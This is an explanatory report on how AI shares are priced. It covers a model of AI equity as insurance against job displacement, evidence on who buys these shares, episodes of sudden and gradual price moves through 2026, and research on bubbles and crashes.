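Unlike a government bond, a share in an AI company may pay far more if AI takes its owner's job, because the company's profits would rise as wages fell. Workers who fear being replaced might therefore buy AI shares as insurance, and pay more than the expected profits alone would justify. Chen (2026) models this idea in *Hedging the Singularity* and finds that AI shares can cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, even if investors see only a 1% chance each year of a drastic change. High prices for AI shares could reflect fear as well as optimism, though there is little direct evidence that investors buy them as insurance.

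### Why fear can raise a price

Suppose you have a 10% chance of losing your job to AI, and a share pays $100 if you do and $20 if you don't. The share's expected payoff is $28. Ignoring interest, someone who values every dollar equally would pay up to $28 for it.

Suppose a dollar would be worth three times as much to you after displacement, because you would have fewer of them. The share's value to you then depends on each outcome's probability multiplied by the value of a dollar in that outcome, which gives 0.3 for displacement and 0.9 for no displacement. Dividing both by their sum, 1.2, gives weights of 25% and 75%. These add up to 100%, so a certain payment of $1 is still worth $1.

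| | Displaced | Not displaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Value of a dollar | 3 | 1 | |
| Probability × value | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Weight | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Payoff | $100 | $20 | |
| Weight × payoff | $25 | $15 | $40 |

The share is worth $40 to you, which is $12 more than its expected payoff. Another share that pays $20 if AI displaces you and about $28.90 if it doesn't has the same expected payoff, but it is worth only about $26.70 to you.

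An outsider who saw the $40 price and ignored the insurance motive would conclude that investors put the chance of displacement at 25% instead of 10%.

### How the model works

Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, divides the economy into a household and AI owners. The household represents ordinary investors, whose trading sets the prices of listed shares. The AI owners also hold private AI equity that the household can't buy, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies. Some of this equity may be in companies not yet founded. Chen takes that point from a 2012 paper by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, who argued that investors can't fully protect themselves against future innovators because they can't buy shares in those innovators' companies today.

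Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If humanity survives it, four things happen in the main setting:

- The economy's total consumption rises by 50%.
- The household's share of consumption halves, so it consumes 25% less than before (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).
- Listed AI companies' part of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their former level.
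- Other companies' dividends rise by 20%.

AI shares thus pay most when the household is worst off. The household prices any share with this equation:

P = E[β × (c′ / c)^(−γ) × (P′ + D′)]

This equation applies Chow and colleagues' saving rule for bonds to shares. E is again the average over all outcomes, P is today's price, P′ and D′ are next year's price and dividend, and c and c′ are the household's consumption this year and next. Chen sets patience, β (beta), to 0.96 and risk aversion, γ, to 4. When consumption falls by 25%, a dollar becomes worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much, close to the factor of three in the example above.

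Dividing by today's dividend gives the price-dividend ratio v, the price of a share for each dollar it pays a year:

v = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p)(v + 1) + p(1 − ξ) × 0.75^(−γ) × J × (v′ + 1)]

- g is ordinary yearly growth, set to 2%.
- p is the yearly chance of a singularity, and ξ (xi) is the chance that it causes extinction.
- J is the jump in dividends, 3.2 for AI shares and 1.2 for others.
- v′ is the price-dividend ratio after a singularity.

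If p is 1% and there is no extinction risk, v′ is about 19.5 for AI shares and v is 26.5. Chen's shorter formula, which treats v′ as equal to v, would give about 76 for AI shares in this case, so the exact figures are more reliable.

The model assumes the same 25% fall in consumption however many AI shares the household owns. A real household that bought enough of them would not suffer such a loss, and would stop paying extra for more. The premium therefore depends on AI shares providing useful insurance without ever covering most of the loss. That is plausible for people who live mainly on wages and own few shares, but less so for the wealthy investors who own most of the stock market.

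### The size of the premium

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares: price ÷ dividend | Other shares: price ÷ dividend | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk lowers the premium on AI shares because nobody would be alive to collect the dividends. But even with a one-in-five chance that the singularity kills everyone, AI shares are 70% more expensive than other shares.

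Part of the gap would remain even if the household didn't fear becoming poorer, because AI dividends grow faster after a singularity. If the household kept two thirds of its share of consumption instead of half, a singularity would leave it no worse off. In that case, a new calculation with Chen's equation puts AI shares at 11.8 times their dividends and other shares at 9.7 times, a ratio of 1.2. Most of the premium in the 1% case therefore comes from the household's fear of becoming poorer.

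Chen compares these results with the Nasdaq Composite, which has gained roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, and calls the match suggestive. The match is weak support because, as Chen acknowledges, faster earnings growth explains some of the gain, and the S&P 500 contains many AI shares too. The comparison also starts seven years before ChatGPT was released.

### Do investors buy AI shares as insurance?

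In a survey by the investment publisher The Motley Fool, reported on Webull, 93% of people who own AI shares were confident that AI companies would deliver strong long-run returns. About nine in ten planned to hold their AI shares or buy more, according to KRDO. These answers give no sign that owners also hold the shares as insurance against losing income to AI, but they don't rule it out.

Lodolini and Rouhana (2025), two executives of the wealth-technology company Alpheya, recommended the insurance strategy, arguing that people need portfolios that provide income if AI makes pay less secure. Their company stands to gain if more people invest, and their advice is not evidence that people invest this way.

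Hindustan Times' *AI Investors Are Racing to Get Insurance on the Biggest Market Bet* (2026) reports that investors, traders and even technology executives were looking for protection against a fall in AI shares. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) suggests that such worries should make investors demand a higher return from shares, because a few AI companies now drive so much of the market. That would lower share prices, whereas Chen predicts the opposite. The post acknowledges that the risks AI poses to a person's job and portfolio may partly offset each other.

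A more direct test is whether AI shares earn less than other shares on average, since buyers of insurance accept a poor return in exchange for protection. In a new calculation for the 1% case without extinction risk, the expected return is about 7.3% a year for AI shares and 9.9% for others.

Borri and colleagues found higher returns for the companies most exposed to growth in AI use, the reverse of what the insurance theory predicts. They note that investors may have been revising their views of which companies AI would help or hurt. Growing fear of a singularity could also have produced high returns for a while. In Chen's model, if investors raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.1% to 0.5%, AI shares would gain about 49% and other shares only 13%. Two years of high returns are therefore evidence against the insurance theory, but not strong evidence.

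### Are the most exposed people the buyers?

Many workers fear losing their jobs to AI. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of this happening to them within two years. The figure was 21% in more exposed occupations and 16% in less exposed ones. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in layoffs or fall in job openings in exposed occupations, but people need only expect a loss to have a reason to insure against it. Still, most people who lose a job find another, so this fear is much milder than fear of a singularity that permanently halves workers' share of the economy. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* also found that concern grew during 2025, although workers on the whole expected AI to change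 many jobs rather than eliminate human labour on a large scale.

Some of the workers exposed to AI can afford shares. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites Pew figures showing average pay of $33 an hour in the jobs most exposed to AI and $20 in the least exposed. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) counted 37.1 million American workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations where people are better able than most to cope with losing a job. The other 10.6 million need insurance more but probably have less money to buy shares.

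The divide between young workers and older investors is a particular problem for the theory. Fortune (2026) describes young people facing the greatest squeeze in jobs exposed to AI while older investors benefit from rising AI shares. Retired people have no wages to lose to AI, so in the earlier example they would value the share at about $28 and willingly sell it to a worried worker for $40. If enough of them sold, the price would fall towards $28. Chen's model leaves out this trade because it represents all ordinary investors as one household.

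Worried workers may also take less risk. Nicodano, Bagliano and Fugazza, in *Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk*, found that the possibility of a rare disaster such as long-term unemployment makes people invest more cautiously early in their careers. *Labor Market Uncertainty and Portfolio Choice Puzzles* reaches a similar conclusion about young workers with uncertain jobs. Neither study examines a share that pays out when its owner is displaced, but a nervous worker may not make that distinction and may keep more cash instead.

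Employees of AI companies often hold shares that add to their financial risk instead of insuring against it. Fortune points out that a young employee's salary, bonus, career and shares may all depend on the AI boom. If it ends, they could lose their job and much of their savings at the same time.

### Would the shares pay out?

AI shares work as insurance only if listed AI companies keep a good part of the gains, which could instead go to customers, private companies or companies founded later.

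A collapse in wages might also hurt AI shares. In a passage of the Citrini essay quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, the first layoffs widen profit margins and lift share prices. Consumer spending collapses later, so the shares might protect only people who sold them early. Chen avoids this problem by assuming that total consumption jumps by 50%.

Taxes could take much of the payout too, because a government facing mass unemployment would have strong reason to tax AI profits. If it took half of the $100 in the two-outcome example, the share would be worth 0.25 × $50 + 0.75 × $20 = $27.50 to the worried buyer instead of $40. If it took the whole company, the share would be worth $15, all from the outcome in which the worker keeps the job. If the government gave the money to displaced workers, they would need less insurance, which would lower the price further.

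### What the 2026 listings can show

If the household could buy all AI equity, it could share fully in the gains from a singularity, and the premium would almost disappear. In the 1% case, the ratio between AI shares and others would fall from 2.0 to about 1.04, according to another new calculation.

The SpaceX and Anthropic listings were a small step in that direction. Ordinary investors still cannot buy most of Anthropic's shares or any of OpenAI's, and nobody can yet buy shares in companies that will be founded in the 2030s. The model therefore predicts at most a small fall in other AI shares relative to the rest of the market.

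AI shares fell heavily around Anthropic's listing, but the fall began before the company published its prospectus and had more likely causes. Investors may also have sold shares such as Nvidia's to pay for Anthropic's, which would lower the prices of those shares even if nobody wanted insurance. Strong demand for the offering doesn't show that investors wanted insurance either, since both optimists and workers afraid of losing income to AI would want to own a leading lab. A better test would be whether AI shares earn lower average returns than other shares over many years, and whether the difference shrinks as more labs list.

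### What governments could do

Chen argues that people who cannot insure themselves may want to stop AI development even when they would probably benefit from it. In one example, a singularity has a 70% chance of raising a household's share of consumption and a 30% chance of halving it. The household would still permanently give up 1% of its consumption to block AI.

This example uses a risk aversion of 10, compared with 4 for the share prices. In a new calculation that uses 4 and leaves out extinction, the household would let development go ahead. Chen had AI agents write most of the paper and warns in a preface that the general version of this result is wrong as written. The general version holds only without extinction risk.

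The most direct remedy would be to let ordinary investors buy more AI equity, but they can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet. Chen therefore considers taxing the AI owners' consumption after a singularity and giving the proceeds to the household. Unlike the profit tax discussed above, this tax would not affect listed companies' dividends.

If the household started with 70% of total consumption and 15% of the proceeds were wasted, a 30% tax in the main setting would leave the household consuming about 11% more than before the singularity instead of 25% less. In Chen's more extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold while the household's share falls by 95%. Without the tax, the household's consumption would halve. With a 30% tax, it would rise to 3.5 times its former level, even if 27% of the proceeds were wasted.

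In the extreme case without transfers, the equation gives no finite price for AI shares. Chen interprets this as a sign of how desperately the household would want insurance. It is also a sign that the model no longer describes real investors, who have limited money.

Chen suggests designing such transfers in advance, so that a singularity would trigger them. If investors believed the promise, AI shares would immediately lose much of their appeal as insurance. With the 30% tax and 15% waste, the ratio in the 1% case would fall from 2.0 to about 1.1, even if investors still thought transformative AI was just as likely.

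## Whether prices adjust gradually or suddenly: the cases compared

Between November 2022 and December 2026, AI-related prices sometimes changed within hours and sometimes over weeks. The table compares seven episodes. The share of each move that came in a single day was calculated for this report.

| Trigger and price | Size | Part made in one day | Already public? | Reversed within three months? | Rival causes |
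|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release: employers with the most exposed staff, relative to the least exposed (2022) | +5% in 11 trading days | About 9% on an average day | No | No | Hopes of lower interest rates |
| DeepSeek's R1: Nvidia (January 2025) | −20% in two trading days | 84% | Yes, for a week | Almost, then fell again | Crowded holdings |
| Oracle's order backlog: Oracle (September 2025) | +36% | All of it | No | Yes, entirely | A new sales forecast in the same report |
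| Anthropic's office tools: software index (January to April 2026) | −26% | About 14% | Yes, for days | No | Weak results, forced selling |
| Doubts about AI profits: Nasdaq Composite (October to November 2026) | −17.9% | About 26% | Partly | Too early; a third regained by 4 December | Interest rates, the election, Nvidia's troubles |
| Anthropic's listing: its shares (24 November to 3 December 2026) | +52% | Not known | Yes | Too early | Index funds, few shares to trade |
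| 30 model releases: US government bond yields (2022 to 2025) | About −0.1 percentage points | About a tenth in three days | No, the fall began earlier | Not within six weeks | Other news |

The most abrupt moves, at Nvidia and Oracle, each involved one company and one piece of news. Indexes look more gradual partly because their members fall on different days, so the average declines for weeks even if each company falls suddenly. For example, Alphabet and Intel plunged in late October 2026, and Nvidia three weeks later.

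The speed of a price move was a poor guide to whether it lasted. The gap after ChatGPT's release widened slowly and persisted. Oracle's shares rose 36% in a day, but by 10 December 2025 they had already fallen below their price before the jump, even before the company reported disappointing results that evening. Software shares fell over about ten weeks but recovered by October.

Investors reacted late to DeepSeek and to Anthropic's plug-ins, but overnight to Oracle's backlog and almost at once to the Chinese model Kimi K3. A backlog is a single number that investors can compare with a forecast, whereas they have to work out how a new model will affect profits.

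A list like this also leaves out slow changes, because journalists and researchers mostly write about large, sudden moves. AI shares rose more than 500% between ChatGPT's release and 6 October 2026, far more than any move in the table, but the average rise was about 0.2% per trading day.

### Why prices might adjust gradually

Investors may learn slowly because the evidence arrives slowly. Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) models investors who can't observe how much a new technology raises productivity and have to infer it from the companies already using it.

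Suppose an investor expects AI to raise a company's profit by 10%, with a margin of error of 10 points. A quarterly report then points to 20%, with a margin of error of 20 points. The best estimate is an average that weights each figure by one divided by the square of its margin of error, which gives 12%. Two more reports like it would raise the estimate to 13.3% and then 14.3%. Each report moves the estimate less than the one before because the investor already has more information.

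Learning of this kind should produce lasting price moves around company reports, and those moves should get smaller over the years. The second prediction fits the evidence badly, since AI shares moved more in late 2026 than in 2022. But investors in 2026 were judging different models and much larger spending, so they had new things to learn. A small change in expected long-run growth can also move a share price a lot.

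Investors may also react too little at first. Studies of ordinary companies have often found that shares keep rising for weeks after unexpectedly good results and keep falling after unexpectedly bad ones. Other traders could predict this drift and profit from it. They could not do the same with price changes that come from investors learning over time, because an investor who expects to raise an estimate next quarter should raise it now.

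Oracle's shares fell after September 2025 instead of drifting upwards. The ChatGPT gap, which grew by about 0.45% a day, looks more like a slow reaction, but a single event isn't enough to show that the growth was predictable. Bond yields start to fall two or three weeks before model releases, which a slow reaction to those releases can't explain.

### Why prices might turn suddenly

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why traders who know a share is overpriced may keep holding it. In the model, overoptimistic investors keep the price growing faster than the normal return, and at some point it passes what the company is worth. Professional traders notice this one after another, and none knows how many noticed earlier. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold, so each tries to collect the gains and sell just before the rest.

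If the company's true value grows at r from then on, the overpriced part of the price after t years is:

B = 1 − e^(−(g − r)t)

If g exceeds r by 25 percentage points, 39% of the price is excess after two years (B = 0.39). A trader who stays invested earns the extra growth but loses B in a collapse, so staying pays as long as the yearly rate of collapse is below (g − r) / B. Here the limit is 0.64 a year, or about 5% a month. A trader who is certain that 39% of a share's price is excess should therefore still hold it if the chance of a collapse this month is 4%.

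News that everyone sees at the same time can end the waiting, even if it contains little new information, because each trader can expect the others to sell. A first drop in the price can have the same effect. This would explain why Nvidia fell after DeepSeek's app topped the download chart rather than when DeepSeek published its technical reports. It also matches Brad Conger's account of investors giving up together in autumn 2026.

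In the model, a full collapse is permanent because the price falls to what the company is worth. Nvidia's near-recovery by mid-February 2025 fits the model only if too few traders had joined the selling to cause a full collapse. The model allows for both lasting collapses and recoveries, so one episode can hardly refute it.

*Differences of Opinion, Short-Sales Constraints, and Market Crashes* (Hong and Stein, 2003) models a market in which pessimists can't easily bet against a share. While optimists set the price, nobody learns how bad the pessimists' information is. Suppose a share trades at $100, and the pessimists would buy it at $90 if their information is mildly bad but only at $60 if it is very bad. Some optimists sell, and the price drops to $90. If the pessimists still don't buy, the remaining owners can guess that the information is very bad, and the price falls towards $60 without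 any further news.

The theory predicts large falls without important news, shares that move together more when the market declines, and falls that tend to be larger than rises. Hong and Stein expect this last pattern to be strongest after heavy trading. The software sell-off fits some of this, since modest plug-ins preceded losses at companies as different as Omnicom and RELX. Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025 is a weak test of the trading-volume prediction, because the heavy trading came with the fall rather than before it.

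Hidden pessimism is a less convincing explanation for large listed companies, whose shares are fairly easy to short. Investors had openly bet against Nvidia, and bets against the main software fund were close to a record in February 2026. Share prices also rose suddenly, by 36% at Oracle and more than 20% at Salesforce. The explanation applies better to labs that are still private.

Borrowing can make a fall in prices larger, whatever started it. Suppose an investor puts in $50, borrows $50 and buys $100 of shares, and the lender requires the investor's own money to make up at least half of the holding. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $90 and the investor's stake is $40. The investor then has to sell $10 of shares to get back to half, which pushes the price down further. Brunnermeier points out in lecture slides that "trivial news" can start such a decline, and that losses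 on loans can also damage the lenders.

If investors' borrowing were the main cause, unrelated investments should fall together and then rebound once the forced selling ends. Bitcoin, gold and silver did fall along with software shares in early February 2026. But software shares continued to fall until April, and Nvidia's first rebound after DeepSeek did not last. Forced selling probably worsened the losses on some days without causing the longer declines. Companies' own debts mattered more in autumn 2026, when CoreWeave fell much further than the less indebted Nvidia.

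### How shares can rise and fall without anyone being irrational

Most of these explanations of sudden falls assume that prices were too high beforehand. Pástor and Veronesi show that shares in a new technology can rise and then fall even if investors price them correctly throughout.

In their model, a few companies first try the technology on a small scale. If it fails, the rest of the economy is barely affected, so investors can spread the risk across many holdings and don't demand much extra return. If it works well, the whole economy becomes likely to adopt it. Everyone's wealth then depends on the same technology, so investors can no longer spread the risk and demand a higher return.

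Suppose a company will produce $10 of cash per share next year, growing at 4% a year, and investors want a return of 10%. The share is worth about $167. Good news about a technology raises next year's cash to $12, and the share rises to $200. Investors then realise that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and they want a return of 12%. The share falls to $150, even though the company is more profitable than at the start.

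Nobody could have profited by predicting the fall, because investors did not know in advance that the technology would be adopted. Historians see a rise and fall in stock prices every time because they study the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found similar patterns for American railways before the Civil War and for the internet. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq index's volatility tripled, and the index's usual move for each 1% move in the wider market doubled.

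Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute that the model produces such a fall under realistic conditions. In the model's simpler version, the economy decides once, on a fixed date, whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting now, and the required return jumps. If adoption can happen at any time, each piece of good news only brings adoption somewhat closer. The required return then rises in small steps, higher expected profits outweigh these increases, and in the main setting the share price never falls.

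Pástor and Veronesi reported a rise and fall for this version too, but in the ratio of share prices to the accounting value of companies' capital. Gutierrez and Ready show that this ratio falls because the capital grows faster than share prices.

The theory requires prices to fall while profits improve. During the dot-com crash, profits fell along with prices. For AI companies, Gutierrez and Ready found that prices and profits rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Nvidia's fall in November 2026, just after it raised its revenue forecast, looks more like what the theory requires. But news of an accounting investigation came out the same day, and several other AI companies had disappointing results that autumn. Weaker profit expectations explain more of the autumn sell-off than a higher required return caused by AI's success.

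### Formal tests for bubbles

Economists have tried to detect bubbles from the pattern of prices alone. The usual test estimates an equation like this one:

change in price = a + b × previous price + recent changes + error

If b is zero, a high price today does not predict a larger rise tomorrow. If b is above zero, the price is "explosive": it tends to rise faster as it gets higher. Researchers repeat the test over many periods to find when explosive growth began and ended.

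Wang and Chen review this test and several others in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* but do not run any of them. They propose combining five kinds of evidence: which companies depend on AI, what their cash flows could justify, how prices move, how much hype and share selling there is, and whether capital spending can pay for itself. They base their verdict of "localized bubble dynamics" on a qualitative reading of other people's evidence. They saw the greatest danger in private labs, thinly profitable applications and speculative data centres, and considered the leading suppliers better supported. The autumn sell-off started with small data-centre companies, but Nvidia then also lost almost half its value. They also caution that a market can look like a bubble for years, or return to normal because earnings catch up.

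Three other papers tested for bubbles. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, examined the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven", the seven largest American technology companies. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adjusted the test for periods of unusually large price swings, which can cause false alarms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, removed the part of the price that technology might justify before testing.

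| Study | Period | Nasdaq | Companies with the clearest signs of a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubble | All of the seven except Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | 2022 to early 2026 | None | Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC and Micron |
| Chen and colleagues | 2020 to 2025 | None after adjustment | Tesla and Apple |

The results depend heavily on the method. One study finds bubbles in all of the seven stocks except Apple, while another finds them in only two, including Apple.

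Chen and colleagues also simulated a technology boom in which every price was correct. The standard test wrongly detected a bubble in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to prices relative to dividends. Its expected false-positive rate was 5%. A new technology can make profits grow explosively for a while, and the test doesn't distinguish this from speculation.

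To correct for this, they estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, patents and spending on information technology from 2006 to 2019, then used this to predict its level from 2020 to 2025. The index averaged about 17% below the prediction, and the gap was not explosive. They did find weak signs of a bubble in one version with extra economic variables. The main difficulty is that high share prices can themselves encourage companies to buy more technology, so the method can treat data centres funded by speculation as a justification for the price. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the result as a failure to find a bubble, not proof that there was none.

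Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 in their main results, though a chart in the same paper gives January to August 2024. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, so the "collapse" in the test was an end to explosive growth, not a crash. The episodes at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron were still under way when the data ended. Micron later fell 53% from its 2026 high, but this is weak evidence that the test works, because Intel, which the study did not include, fell even more, and the threshold is loose enough that about one in ten shares would cross it by chance.

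### What happened to industries whose shares doubled

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares rose by at least 100% in two years, both in total and relative to the market. In 21 of those cases the shares then crashed, meaning they fell by at least 40% from a peak within the next two years.

| Rise over two years | American industries that crashed | Foreign sectors that crashed |
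|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |
| Any two-year period, for comparison | 14% | 24% |

Most of the crashes were sudden. In 17 of the 21, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month. But the timing was hard to guess, and prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. Some industries kept rising. American health shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years.

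Booms that ended in a crash tended to have more new share sales, rising volatility, faster price growth towards the end and larger gains among young companies. Sales growth did not help to identify which American industries would crash, so strong revenue at AI suppliers is weak evidence that they will avoid one. Four of the 40 cases belong to the dot-com boom, so the sample contains fewer than 40 independent episodes.

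An index of chip companies gained 87.5% in the first nine months of 2026 alone, so chip shares had probably passed the 100% mark by October. Alphabet, Oracle, SpaceX and Anthropic had also sold or announced very large amounts of new shares that year. On this record, an investor in early October should have put the chance of a crash in chip shares at about 50% or higher. By 20 November, Nvidia, Intel and Micron had each fallen more than 40%. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers many other industries, was not close to a 40% fall.

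### Why a later fall does not prove that the earlier price was wrong

Suppose a share will be worth $300 if AI profits arrive by 2030 and $40 if they don't, and the chance that they arrive is 25%. Ignoring interest and risk, the correct price is $105. There is a 75% chance that the share will fall to $40, a loss of 62%, even though paying $105 was not a mistake.

Testing whether such prices are too high requires averaging over many cases. Greenwood and colleagues found that the 40 industries gained 7% on average in the year after doubling and nothing over two years, because those that kept rising offset those that crashed. This agrees with Fama's view that large rises do not predict unusually low returns. But shareholders would normally want a positive return for taking a one-in-two risk of a crash. The 15 industries that had risen 150% did worse, earning 28% less than a safe investment over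 two years. This is some evidence that the most extreme prices were too high, though the sample is small and the result only marginally significant.

Information that investors ignored at the time is better evidence that they mispriced a share than a later fall in its price. In September 2025, Oracle's investors could already have known that one unprofitable customer accounted for much of the backlog and that the data centres would be expensive. Anyone who sold Nvidia because of DeepSeek's low training cost could have read about it a month earlier. Software shares regained their losses in 2026, but this doesn't prove that investors were wrong to worry in February, because the danger they feared was several years away.

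### The answer for each group

Private AI labs' valuations jump because investors set a new price only when they put in money, and nobody can see how opinions changed between funding rounds. Anthropic's listed shares have swung widely, but three weeks of trading with few shares available is too little to establish a pattern.

**Suppliers.** Shares in chipmakers and data-centre companies mostly rose gradually and fell abruptly, as the theories of sudden reversal predict. But an abrupt fall in this group can take one day, as with DeepSeek, or six weeks. Only about a fifth of Nvidia's 47.5% fall in autumn 2026 came on the last day.

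Investors repriced software firms in a series of shocks, each affecting a different type of business, from legal publishing to cybersecurity. Prices recovered more slowly, but higher profit forecasts explain only a little of the recovery, so it probably wasn't caused mainly by investors learning from the firms' results.

Companies with many staff exposed to AI are the best evidence that prices adjust gradually, since their stocks' lead over other stocks grew over two weeks and lasted at least three months. The evidence from later model releases is weaker, so this pattern depends heavily on one event.

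Bond yields moved the most slowly, starting before a model release and continuing for weeks after it. This pattern could reflect a gradual change in beliefs or a response to unrelated news in the same weeks. Estimates based on three-day windows show very little movement, so if bond investors do react to new models, they react very little on the day of release.
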